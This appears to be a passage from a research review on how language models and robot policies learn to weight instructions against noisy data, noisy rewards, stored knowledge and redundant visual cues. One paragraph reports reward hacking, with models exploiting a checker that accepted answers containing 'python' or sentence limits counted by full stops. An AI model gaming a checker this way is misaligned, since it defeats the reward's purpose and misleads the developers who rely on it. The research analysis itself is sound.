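| 100% | 1.01 | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 13.3 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Ideal predictor that knows the test reliability | 1 or 0.9 | 15.9 | 4.7 |

The learned weights closely match how reliable the instructions were in training. They don't change with the instructions' reliability at test time, because these prompts contain no information about it.

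The discount explains only part of the shortfall of the networks in the third row, which got 60% of the ideal benefit when every test description was relevant. An ideal predictor that wrongly assumed 90% reliability would have gained a benefit worth 10.8 examples, or 68% of the ideal. The rest of the shortfall comes from imperfect learning, which also left the networks in the first row a tenth below the ideal.

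### Why the two mistakes cost different amounts

Giving a description too much weight adds exactly as much error as giving it too little, even though the networks in the last column of the table that relied on descriptions too much did almost as well as the ideal predictor.

For a network that gives the description a weight of w when the share of relevant descriptions is p, the expected error exceeds the minimum by

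$$d\,(\tau_0^2-\tau^2)\,(w-p)^2$$

Here d is 5, $\tau_0^2$ is 10, and a precision of 10 means that $\tau^2$ is 0.1. A weight 0.1 above or below the best value adds 0.495 to the error. When all descriptions are relevant, the lowest error is 0.5, and a weight of 0.9 raises it to 0.995. When only 90% are relevant, the lowest error is 9.91, and a weight of 1 raises it to 10.40.

The same extra error therefore doubles the total in one case and increases it by 5% in the other. The difference looks even larger when measured in worked examples, since reducing the error from 0.995 to 0.5 requires about five more examples, while reducing it from 10.40 to 9.91 requires a small fraction of one.

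A learned discount is most wasteful, then, when instructions are excellent, because little else is going wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested networks trained only on relevant descriptions in a setting where a tenth of the descriptions were irrelevant. When the prompt also contained six or more worked examples, these networks did worse with a description than without one. A description with a precision of 10 counts for as much as ten examples, so an irrelevant one can outweigh six or nine accurate examples. Because their training included no irrelevant descriptions, the networks treated every description as relevant, even when the examples plainly contradicted it.

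Networks trained on 1% irrelevant descriptions avoided this harm, although they gave descriptions nearly the same weight when there were no examples. Bayes' rule explains why such a small share matters. No evidence can lower a probability of exactly 100%, but a few contradictory examples can outweigh odds of 99 to 1.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different rule

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning instead makes responses more likely the more reward they earn. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

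$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

In this formula, π gives the trained model's probabilities for each response y, π₀ gives the starting model's, and R(y) is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π by setting the slope to zero for each response, which gives

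$$\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Now divide the responses into those that comply with a constraint and those that don't, and let Δ be the difference in expected reward between the two groups. If all responses within a group have the same expected reward, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{not})} = \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{comply})}{\pi_0(\text{not})} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

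Training shifts the log-odds of complying by Δ/β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this shift as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). Control theorists had found a formula of the same form by 2007, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

An unreliable checker reduces the gap Δ. A perfect checker, which gives every compliant response a reward of 1 and every other response 0, produces a gap of 1. A checker that rewards 60% of compliant responses and 40% of the others produces a gap of 0.2. The gap can be negative, for instance when judges usually prefer answers that exceed the length limit. The table shows the best possible compliance rate for a model that starts at 50%.

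| Gap in expected reward | Strong penalty (β = 0.25) | Weak penalty (β = 0.05) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | any rate |
| −0.2 | 31% | 2% | 0% |

With a strong penalty, reinforcement learning on an unreliable reward lastingly lowers an instruction's weight, much as fine-tuning on unreliable data does. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the responses with the highest expected reward, so what matters is whether obeying earns more or less on average, not how much more or less. Fine-tuning on data in which 60% of the answers obey a heading trains a model to obey it 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would push that rate towards 100% if obeying earned slightly more reward on average, and towards 0% if it earned slightly less.

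If the reward doesn't depend on the constraint, the gap is zero and the optimum keeps the starting model's compliance rate, including any discount the model learned in fine-tuning. But with β = 0.25, even a gap of 0.2 would raise a model's compliance from 91% to about 96%.

### Noisy rewards in practice

Training does not always reach the best possible policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the policy changes during training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Without a penalty, the probability of bad responses shrinks whenever the checker rewards good responses more often than bad ones. Noise slows this decline but does not change the outcome. Adding a penalty produces a stable mixture of good and bad responses, as in the first two columns of percentages above. The exact percentages would differ because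 GRPO also rescales rewards within each group.

Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs, with no penalty and with random errors added to the rewards. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate rewards. With a gap of 0.7, it reached 18.6%. With a gap of 0.3, it reached 16.0% if all the errors were correct programs being rejected and 14.6% if they were all wrong programs being accepted. With a gap of −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

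The collapse fits the prediction that a negative gap reverses learning. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind, so the experiment can't show that noise only slows training. A developer with a fixed budget would still get a worse model from slower learning.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but also reduce final accuracy when there is a penalty or a fixed budget. Tolerance for these errors varies between models. In one experiment, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

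Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because the trigger gave too little advantage.

These experiments measured correct answers, so their numbers don't carry over directly to compliance with instructions, but the same weakness could easily affect a constraint. If a program checks "Answer in one sentence" by counting full stops, a model can earn the reward with three paragraphs joined by semicolons. Such responses would be rare at first, but training would make them common.

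## Competition between the prompt and what the model already knows

A cue's weight depends partly on its competitors, which is why Ernst and Banks's participants relied more on touch when the image became noisy. For a language model, the prompt's strongest competitor is often parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in the model's parameters during training.

Suppose a prompt gives Anna Hale's birthplace as Oslo, but the model learned in training that it was Lyon. Let c be the probability that a birthplace in a prompt is correct, and m the probability that the model's stored answer is correct. If all cities are equally likely beforehand and both sources make random, independent errors, Bayes' rule gives

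$$\frac{P(\text{Oslo})}{P(\text{Lyon})} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{m/(1-m)}$$

If prompts are correct 99% of the time and stored answers only half the time, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of Oslo, the prompt's answer. If stored answers are also correct 99% of the time, the odds are even. If stored answers are correct 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of Lyon, the stored answer, although prompts are as reliable as before.

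### Learning from invented biographies

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied how a model comes to favour either the prompt or what it learned in training. They trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, so it could learn about them only from this text. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The tests used wordings that never appeared in training, so the model couldn't pass by continuing a memorized sentence.

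The researchers ran three tests throughout training. To test recall, they had the network complete a sentence about someone from the training text, such as one stating where she was born, with no other information. To test reading, they gave it a prompt with a paragraph about someone who was not in the training text, along with paragraphs about two other people. To create a conflict, they gave it a prompt with a paragraph about someone from the training text but replaced her details with false ones.

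When each training document gave a person's details only once, the network learned to recall them but not to use the prompt, because nothing earlier in a document helped it predict a detail. Kim and colleagues then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. This time the network learned to use the prompt and later also learned to recall details. When the two conflicted, it consistently followed the prompt, even for people whose details it could recall with high confidence. The formula gives the same result when c is 1, because a source that is never wrong is more reliable than any source that is sometimes wrong.

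Next, the researchers replaced some of the details in the earlier paragraphs with random ones and left the later paragraphs correct. With 1% of details corrupted, the network still followed the prompt early in training, but switched to the stored answer as its recall improved. Kim and colleagues explain that copying from the earlier paragraph can be right at most 99% of the time, so once recall is more accurate than that, the network does better by relying on it. More corruption lowers that limit and, as expected, made the switch come sooner.

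### Losing the ability to use the prompt

The networks trained on corrupted text gradually stopped using the prompt even for people they knew nothing about, although the formula implies that they should still rely on it. The table shows how often, at the end of training, these networks gave the right detail about an unfamiliar person when the prompt contained it.

| Details corrupted in training | Everyone appears equally often | Some people appear far more often |
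|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks in the middle column hardly needed the prompt once they had memorized everyone in the training text. The parts of the network that copy details from the prompt then received little training signal. Weight decay, a standard procedure that pulls parameters towards zero throughout training, would have weakened them.

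Changes in the network's attention fit this explanation. Attention sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. Early in training, it went mostly to the relevant detail in the prompt. Later it shifted to the person's name, which the network uses for recall. These measurements can't show whether the network had lost the ability to copy from the prompt or had learned to treat every name as familiar. In either case, it did much worse than an ideal observer, who would rely on memory for familiar people and on the prompt for everyone else.

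The right-hand column of the table comes from training text in which a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in real text. The second most common person appeared half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The top 5% of people accounted for about three-quarters of all appearances. Many of the others appeared too rarely for the network to memorize them well, so it still had to use the information in the prompt.

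With this text and 1% corruption, when the prompt conflicted with the network's stored answers, the network switched to the stored answers for the most common 5% of people but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. It sometimes followed the prompt even when it could recall the right detail about a rare person, which makes sense if its recall for such people is less than 99% reliable. Without corruption, the network tended to follow the prompt however confident its recall was.

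For the people who appeared most often in the data, the network trained with 1% corruption gave the stored answer in 97% of conflicts and followed the prompt in about 2%, compared with 19.5% and 69.5% without corruption. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, making 1% of the training descriptions irrelevant barely reduced how much the networks relied on descriptions in prompts without worked examples, where they had no other information about the task. Kim and colleagues' network could rely instead on its stored answers, which were even more reliable than the prompts.

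Strengthening the copying mechanism after training only partly reversed this preference. The researchers doubled the output of the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to using the prompt, but the network trained with 1% corruption still gave the stored answer in about 75% of conflicts. A short round of further training could shift the preference in either direction, depending on whether the new text contained errors.

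### The same shift in real language models

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many points during pretraining. The conflict prompts gave false capitals for real countries, and the reading prompts gave capitals for invented ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model followed the prompt in conflicts early in pretraining and later shifted to the capitals it had learned. Larger models ended up relying more on stored knowledge than smaller ones.

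Unlike the small networks trained on every person equally often, Pythia-6.9B remained good at reading about invented countries. This matches the experiments with uneven frequencies, since ordinary text contains many rare facts. But Pythia's developers did not vary the repetition or errors in its training text, so these results can't show that the same properties caused the shift.

The researchers also compared Pythia-6.9B and another open model, OLMo-7B, with versions of each that had gone through instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, on the Tulu dataset.

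| Model | Stored answer, before tuning | Prompt's answer, before tuning | Stored answer, after tuning | Prompt's answer, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Instruction tuning reversed the preference in both models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to examples that encourage a model to stick to the information it receives. However, the comparison covers only the start and end of tuning, and a model's reliance on the prompt can rise and fall in between.

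### Why accurate context can lose influence

In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues measured models' reliance on the prompt every 50 steps during instruction tuning. They tuned Llama, Pythia and Mistral models of about seven billion parameters on three common datasets, including Tulu. One test passage described an earthquake in 2030 that forced Afghanistan's government to move from Kabul to Herat. A model that relied on the passage would name Herat as the capital.

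During tuning on Tulu, the share of a Llama 2 model's answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The decline often began well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, while its scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge and reading were still improving. Adding "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt did not prevent the decline.

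Memorizing more facts does not fully explain why the model relied less on the prompt. The researchers removed the 5% of examples in the Alpaca dataset that mentioned countries or capitals, but reliance on the prompt for questions about capitals still fell. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with context, about 30% of the dataset. It fell even with SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage.

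Removing the 25% of context examples that the model could answer best without the context almost eliminated the decline in reliance on the prompt. For instance, a passage about Lionel Messi's career is little help with a question about which country he plays for, because the model can already answer it without the passage. Such passages are accurate but redundant, so a decline in reliance on the prompt isn't by itself a sign of unreliable training data. Robots can similarly come to ignore instructions when the camera image already predicts the right action.

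Context can also become redundant partway through an answer. During training, the model sees the correct earlier words when it predicts each new one. Goyal and colleagues give the example of listing the top five goalscorers from a country named in the context. Once the first player's name appears, the model can work out the country from it and ignore the context. The same could happen with an instruction to answer in French, since the first few French words are enough to predict that the rest will be French.

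### How the rise and fall can occur

The researchers analysed this process in a Transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input contains three words, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The first is the context, the second the subject and the third the relation, and the network has to output "Bangkok". Its scores for the possible answers are

$$z = a_c v_c + a_s v_s + a_r v_r$$

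The attention weights $a_c$, $a_s$ and $a_r$ add up to 1 and set how much the context, subject and relation contribute. Each $v$ is a list of numbers showing how strongly the corresponding word points to each possible answer. In the main proof, fine-tuning changes only the attention weights.

A training example puts a pressure of 1 − P on the correct answer's score, where P is the probability that the network already gives that answer. The pressure is 0.9 when P is 10% and 0.05 when P is 95%. At first, the network gives the correct answer a low probability on examples that need the context, so these examples exert the most pressure and attention moves towards the context.

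Once the network can answer the examples that require the context, they have little effect on training, and the examples it could answer from memory matter more. If "Thailand" already predicts "Bangkok" more strongly than the context does, shifting attention back to "Thailand" lowers the loss. The network then becomes less likely to follow a context that contradicts a stored fact.

Goyal and colleagues also show that adding pure recall questions strengthens the model's tendency to rely on the subject. If fine-tuning also changes the $v$ terms, the network begins to memorize answers that it initially needed the context to produce, so those examples become redundant too.

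The main proof covers two training updates with a suitably chosen update size. It therefore shows how reliance on the context can rise and then fall, but it doesn't predict how far reliance will fall in a full-sized model. In the Llama model, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, but the researchers don't draw a causal conclusion from this.

The remedies the researchers tested had limited success. Removing the redundant examples worked but lowered performance on standard tests, and it isn't possible when a dataset doesn't separate the context from the question. Adding passages with false facts, equal to 10% of the Alpaca data, helped on similar questions about biographies, but accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. They also tried updating only the parameters that direct attention, to limit the learning of new facts. This helped on one of their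 tests of false facts but not on biographies, and it could lower standard test scores.

### Does instruction tuning raise or lower reliance on the prompt?

Kim and colleagues found that tuning on Tulu made models follow the prompt much more, while Goyal and colleagues found that prompt-following declined during tuning on the same dataset. Both groups tested Pythia-6.9B. Their results differ partly because they measured at different points in tuning. Kim and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of each model, so they could not have seen a peak in between. The same comparison would show only a small rise for the Llama model that went from 30% to 60% and back to 35%.

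That doesn't explain why their increase was so much larger, from 5.3% to 77.7% for Pythia. Differences between the tests probably account for some of the gap, since Kim and colleagues asked only about capitals, while Goyal and colleagues also used biographies, longer passages and famous quotations. Testing a model on both sets of prompts throughout the same tuning run would give a clearer answer.

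Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) showed in *Memory vs. Context?* that results depend heavily on the choice of test. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as a wrong capital, and then a question about it. Rewording the question alone changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. The effect of training after pretraining also varied between model families, lowering the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but raising it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

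The content of the tuning data also affects whether a model relies on the prompt or on what it already knows. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned the same base models on one set of examples, either with relevant context or without it. They tested the models on questions with passages that contradicted stored facts. The Llama 3.1 model tuned with context had an accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 60.7% for the one tuned without. When a test supplied no context, the models tuned with context did worse than the others.

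This is compatible with the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw even when every example had context. Examples with context can teach a model to rely on the prompt more than examples without context would, while those whose context repeats what the model already knows weaken that reliance as training continues.

### A bias against the user's text

A model may also rely less on the prompt because of how the software presents it. Chat software surrounds each message with markers, called a chat template, that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that these markers can make a tuned model worse at using what the user supplied.

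Models had to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park hidden in a long, unrelated text. The worst-affected model recalled 99.3% of the key words without the markers and 84.7% with them, while the original pretrained model had scored 100%. For some other models, the markers changed recall by less than one percentage point.

Removing the markers restored most of the performance, so these models could still read the text. The markers also reduced the models' attention to the user's words. Artificially increasing that attention in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the model's 95.8% without markers. The change slightly worsened performance on questions that required calculations with information from a passage, so it is not a reliable fix.

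Wang and colleagues trace the bias to tuning examples in which the response barely depends on what the user supplied. To find examples that do depend on it, they measured a small tuned model's attention to the user's words as it produced each response. By their main threshold, only about 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, depended strongly on the user's text. That share would change with a different threshold, and it is accurate only if attention is a good measure of dependence.

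To fix this, they added a special token to those instructions during tuning and to every prompt during testing. The token marks prompts that call for close attention to the user's text. People can learn something similar. Participants in a study by Atkins and colleagues learned to weight the same visual cues differently in two contexts.

For a Llama 2 model tuned on ShareGPT, the token raised recall of the hidden sentence from 33.8% to 70.1%, but lowered the model's score from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10 in a general test of chat quality. With another dataset, WizardLM, the quality scores of all three models rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the token can become associated with other features of the examples it marks, especially when there are few of them. Users also have to know when to add the token.

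### From facts to instructions

Most of these experiments set a fact in the prompt against a fact in memory, but one of Goyal and colleagues' tests used an instruction. The model had to end a phrase with "heavy" after the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally continues with "fonder". During tuning on Tulu, the Llama model's compliance rate rose from 40% to 70% and then fell, as it did for facts. Adding false facts to the training data helped with factual conflicts but did not improve compliance on this test.

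Other studies suggest that a model's reliance on the prompt varies with what the prompt contains. *Task Matters* (2026) found that repeating information increases reliance on the prompt. This helps on tasks that depend only on the prompt and hurts on tasks that need stored knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that most of 27 models relied more on claims in documents than on claims from users. Results for facts in a document may therefore not hold for instructions that a user types.

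An ideal observer would also treat facts and instructions differently. A remembered birthplace and a birthplace in the prompt are both evidence about the same fact, so a confident memory is a reason to think the prompt is wrong. But a habit of giving long answers isn't evidence that the heading "Answer in one sentence" is misplaced. If the heading applies 90% of the time for every kind of question, an ideal observer will expect a short answer at least 90% of the time, even for questions that otherwise always get long ones.

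Suppose a model trained on such data gives short answers only half the time to questions that usually get long ones. The heading's 10% error rate is too low to explain this, so there must be another cause, perhaps training examples that the model could predict without reading the heading.

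## Instructions that were accurate but added nothing

An instruction can be right in every training example and still do nothing to lower a model's penalty when the rest of the input already predicts the response. Suppose a robot learns from recorded demonstrations to pick up either a bowl or a bottle. The objects stand in one of two arrangements, both of which include a bowl and a bottle. The table shows two ways of collecting the demonstrations.

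| Arrangement | Instruction and action | Share of data with one task per arrangement | Share of data with both tasks in each arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pick up the bowl | 50% | 25% |
| A | Pick up the bottle | 0% | 25% |
| B | Pick up the bowl | 0% | 25% |
| B | Pick up the bottle | 50% | 25% |

The instruction is always accurate in both datasets. Someone who can't see the table learns one bit of information from it, enough to decide between two equally likely options. Someone who can see the table and knows the training data learns nothing from the instruction if each arrangement has only one task, but still learns a full bit if each arrangement has both.

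Conditional mutual information measures this remaining value. With a for the action, ℓ for the instruction and v for the scene, it is

$$I(a;\ell\mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty left once the terms after the bar are known. If the penalty uses base-2 logarithms, H is also the lowest average penalty a model with that information can reach. Conditional mutual information is therefore exactly how much ignoring the instruction raises that minimum in training.

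By this measure, a noisy instruction can be more informative than an accurate one. If a tenth of the instructions in the dataset with both tasks had nothing to do with the action, the instruction would still add 0.71 bits. A few exceptions also make a redundant instruction useful. If arrangement A went with the bowl 90% of the time and arrangement B with the bottle 90% of the time, the instruction would add 0.47 bits.

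A second sensory cue nearly always helps, because errors in sight and touch are independent and partly cancel. In the one-task dataset, neither the scene nor the instruction has any error. With both standard deviations at zero, the variance of the weighted average is zero for any weights, so the data do not determine the weights. With noise, by contrast, the penalty has a single lowest point, where the model complies as often as the training responses did.

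### How robot data makes instructions redundant

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this problem information collapse. People usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in one setting, so a picture of a cabinet nearly always comes with an instruction to open it. An instruction can't reveal more about the action than there was uncertainty about the instruction itself:

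$$I(a;\ell\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

When the scene predicts the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also derives that language adds little information about the action in such data.

Lian and colleagues tested how much instructions added by training a policy, the model that chooses a robot's movements, without them. They compared its success with that of a normally trained policy on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and on the four suites of LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

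| Tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.7% |

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in the same scene, so a policy that can't read the instruction does no better than chance. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing the instructions cut success on that suite from 95.8% to 9.2%. On another benchmark, where every scene identified its task, removing them raised success by about 2.7 points.

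Redundancy can also arise when developers merge datasets from different laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) taught a policy called π0 one instruction with demonstrations filmed from one viewpoint and another instruction with demonstrations from a different viewpoint. When they gave it the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

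### What happens when the instruction and the scene disagree

Policies that never received instructions show only that a policy can do well without them. Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran a cue-conflict test in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* to find out whether normally trained policies ignore instructions. They kept the starting arrangement fixed, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in the same scene, and recorded which task the robot completed first.

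The main policy tested was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open model OpenVLA. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, it completed the swapped task in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object, where each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, it completed the swapped task in 0 to 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference on LIBERO-Object.

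Those results came from a separate policy for each suite, but a single policy trained on all four followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object. It had learned to use instructions in some scenes and ignore them in others, much as people learned to rely on different depth cues for short and tall cylinders.

A second policy, π0.5, also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal. But on LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. When the instructions were unreadable, it succeeded at the usual tasks only 62 to 72% of the time, so it still depended on instructions it didn't need.

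This shows that redundancy doesn't always lead a model to ignore an instruction. When neither using nor ignoring the instruction raises the training loss, the architecture, earlier training and fine-tuning recipe determine how much the model relies on it. A developer can't predict this from the data alone, and some degrees of reliance produce behaviour that matches neither the instruction nor the other cue.

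*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for many of the trials in which π0.5 completed neither task. After a swap, OpenVLA-OFT reached for the place where the scene's usual target stood. In most trials, π0.5 reached for the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, even though the object was now somewhere else. The instruction did affect π0.5's movement, but the policy used it to recall a location rather than to find the object.

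Zhang and colleagues traced these two effects to separate routes through the network. On one route, the object's name feeds into the parts that process the image, which then feed into the parts that produce movements. On the other, the instruction feeds directly into the movement parts. When the researchers moved the target object, the unaltered policy reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking only the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking only the direct route raised it to 64.

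When the object was in its usual place, the policy still reached it in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. In familiar scenes, finding the object and relying on its usual position lead to the same movement, so training did little to favor finding it. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

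In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also swapped the requested object on LIBERO-Object. Their π0.5 went for the new target in only 13% of trials and the original one in 86.5%. It completed the original task in 69.5% of trials, compared with 30% in Xie and Alanwar's test, so scoring rules can't explain the whole difference. The two groups may have used differently fine-tuned versions of the model. Three other policies went for the original target even more often. Simple classifiers could still identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity, so the policies encoded the new instruction but mostly didn't follow it.

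### The tag that a policy didn't learn

Comparing suites can't prove that redundancy causes neglect, because the suites differ in other ways. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to make the instruction redundant within one suite, LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA needs it. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image from the main camera, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so that the image identified the task. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images, and trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

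The policy did not learn to use the tag, although the data would have let it rely on the tag and neglect the instruction. When the two conflicted, it obeyed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the tagged task in only 7 to 8% of trials, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. The information in the data therefore did not by itself determine whether the policy relied on the instruction.

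Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier training, which had already taught it to use instructions. The policy could therefore fit the new data using the instructions before it learned what the colours meant. A model that guesses evenly among ten tasks gives the correct one a probability of 10%, which leaves an error of 0.9 for training to correct. Once the instruction has raised that probability to 99%, the error falls to 0.01, and learning to use the tag can reduce it very little further.

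They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which the word "red" printed in green slows down a fluent reader who is trying to name the colour of the ink. A child who can't read yet isn't slowed down.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the head start. The square also covered less than 2% of the image, so it may have been hard for the policy to use. Training another policy with the tag but no instructions would show whether a policy can learn to use the tag at all.

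Hermann and Lampinen's earlier paper, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), supports the general idea. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the untrained networks. In some cases, an easy feature that was only weakly predictive suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

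Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a related result for a simple network that processes two kinds of input separately and then adds the results. When trained on both together, the network learns to use only some of its inputs properly, and its random starting values help determine which. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the input a network learns first may not be the one that reduces the penalty most, so the less useful input can gain the early advantage.

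### When the scene wins, and how to weaken it

Unlike the coloured tag, some redundant visual cues do lead policies to ignore the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. π0 attempted the task that matched the camera angle, rather than the instructed one, in 99% of these trials. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. Both had the same training data, which again shows that when cues are redundant, the data doesn't determine how much a policy relies on each one.

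The researchers then made the visual cue harder to use during training. They added a classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and trained the visual part of the policy to make the classifier fail. The features that identified the task kept changing, while the instruction remained reliable. After this training, π0 never followed the camera angle, and it completed the instructed task in 48% of the exchanged trials, up from zero. Its success with the familiar pairings barely changed.

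This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison between suites, because weakening the competing cue made policies rely on instructions that were no more accurate than before. The method isn't dependable yet, since it failed in one of three training runs with π0.5 and the tests involved only two tasks at a time.

Lian and colleagues' remedy instead rewards actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. Their objective is to increase

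$$\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

The fraction divides the probability of the instruction given both the action and the scene by its probability given the scene alone. Its logarithm is positive when knowing the action makes the instruction easier to guess. By Bayes' rule, the fraction also equals how many times more probable the action becomes once the policy has the instruction. The researchers add 64 special tokens that collect information for the movement, and train the model so that these tokens help it predict the instruction.

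Adding the tokens and the new objective raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training data. The tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. When a real robot arm had to pick up one of four vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 using the standard policy.

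These tests measured success with ordinary instructions and didn't check whether the system followed swapped ones, so better control may account for part of the improvement. If the scene predicts the instruction with certainty, the formula's denominator is 1 and the logarithm can't be positive, so the method can only make use of ambiguity that is already in the data. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks.

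A few such demonstrations may not be enough. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, fine-tuned π0.5 on five new tasks set in familiar scenes and one original task, and success on the new tasks rose from zero to 28%. When they included all 40 original tasks instead of one, success on the new tasks reached only 4%. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the policy also trained less on each new task in the larger mixture.

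### Predictions that separate redundancy from noise

A language model could come to ignore the instruction "Answer in one sentence" because it was unreliable or because it was redundant. In one dataset, the instruction might appear above every kind of question but be misplaced a tenth of the time. In another, it might always be accurate but appear only above simple factual questions, which get short answers anyway. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by changing the type of question, which is the competing cue.

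With noise, a well-trained model complies at a rate of 0.9 + 0.1b, where b is how often that type of question gets a short answer without the heading. Compliance therefore stays between 90% and 100% whatever the question. With redundancy, compliance has no such minimum. The predictions for the two datasets are as follows.

| Change | Heading misplaced 10% of the time | Heading accurate but redundant |
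|---|---|---|
| Remove the competing cue, with questions that suggest no particular length | Compliance stays between 90% and 100% | Compliance approaches 100% if the model learned to use the heading, and otherwise falls to the base rate |
| Make the cues conflict, with questions that usually get long answers | Compliance stays near 90% | Compliance can fall as low as zero, and differs between models |
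| Make the competing cue gradually less informative | Compliance changes by at most 10 points | The heading gains influence if the model learned to use it, and otherwise answers drift towards the base rate |
| Retrain with the heading above all kinds of questions, without changing its accuracy | Compliance stays near 90% | Compliance approaches 100% |

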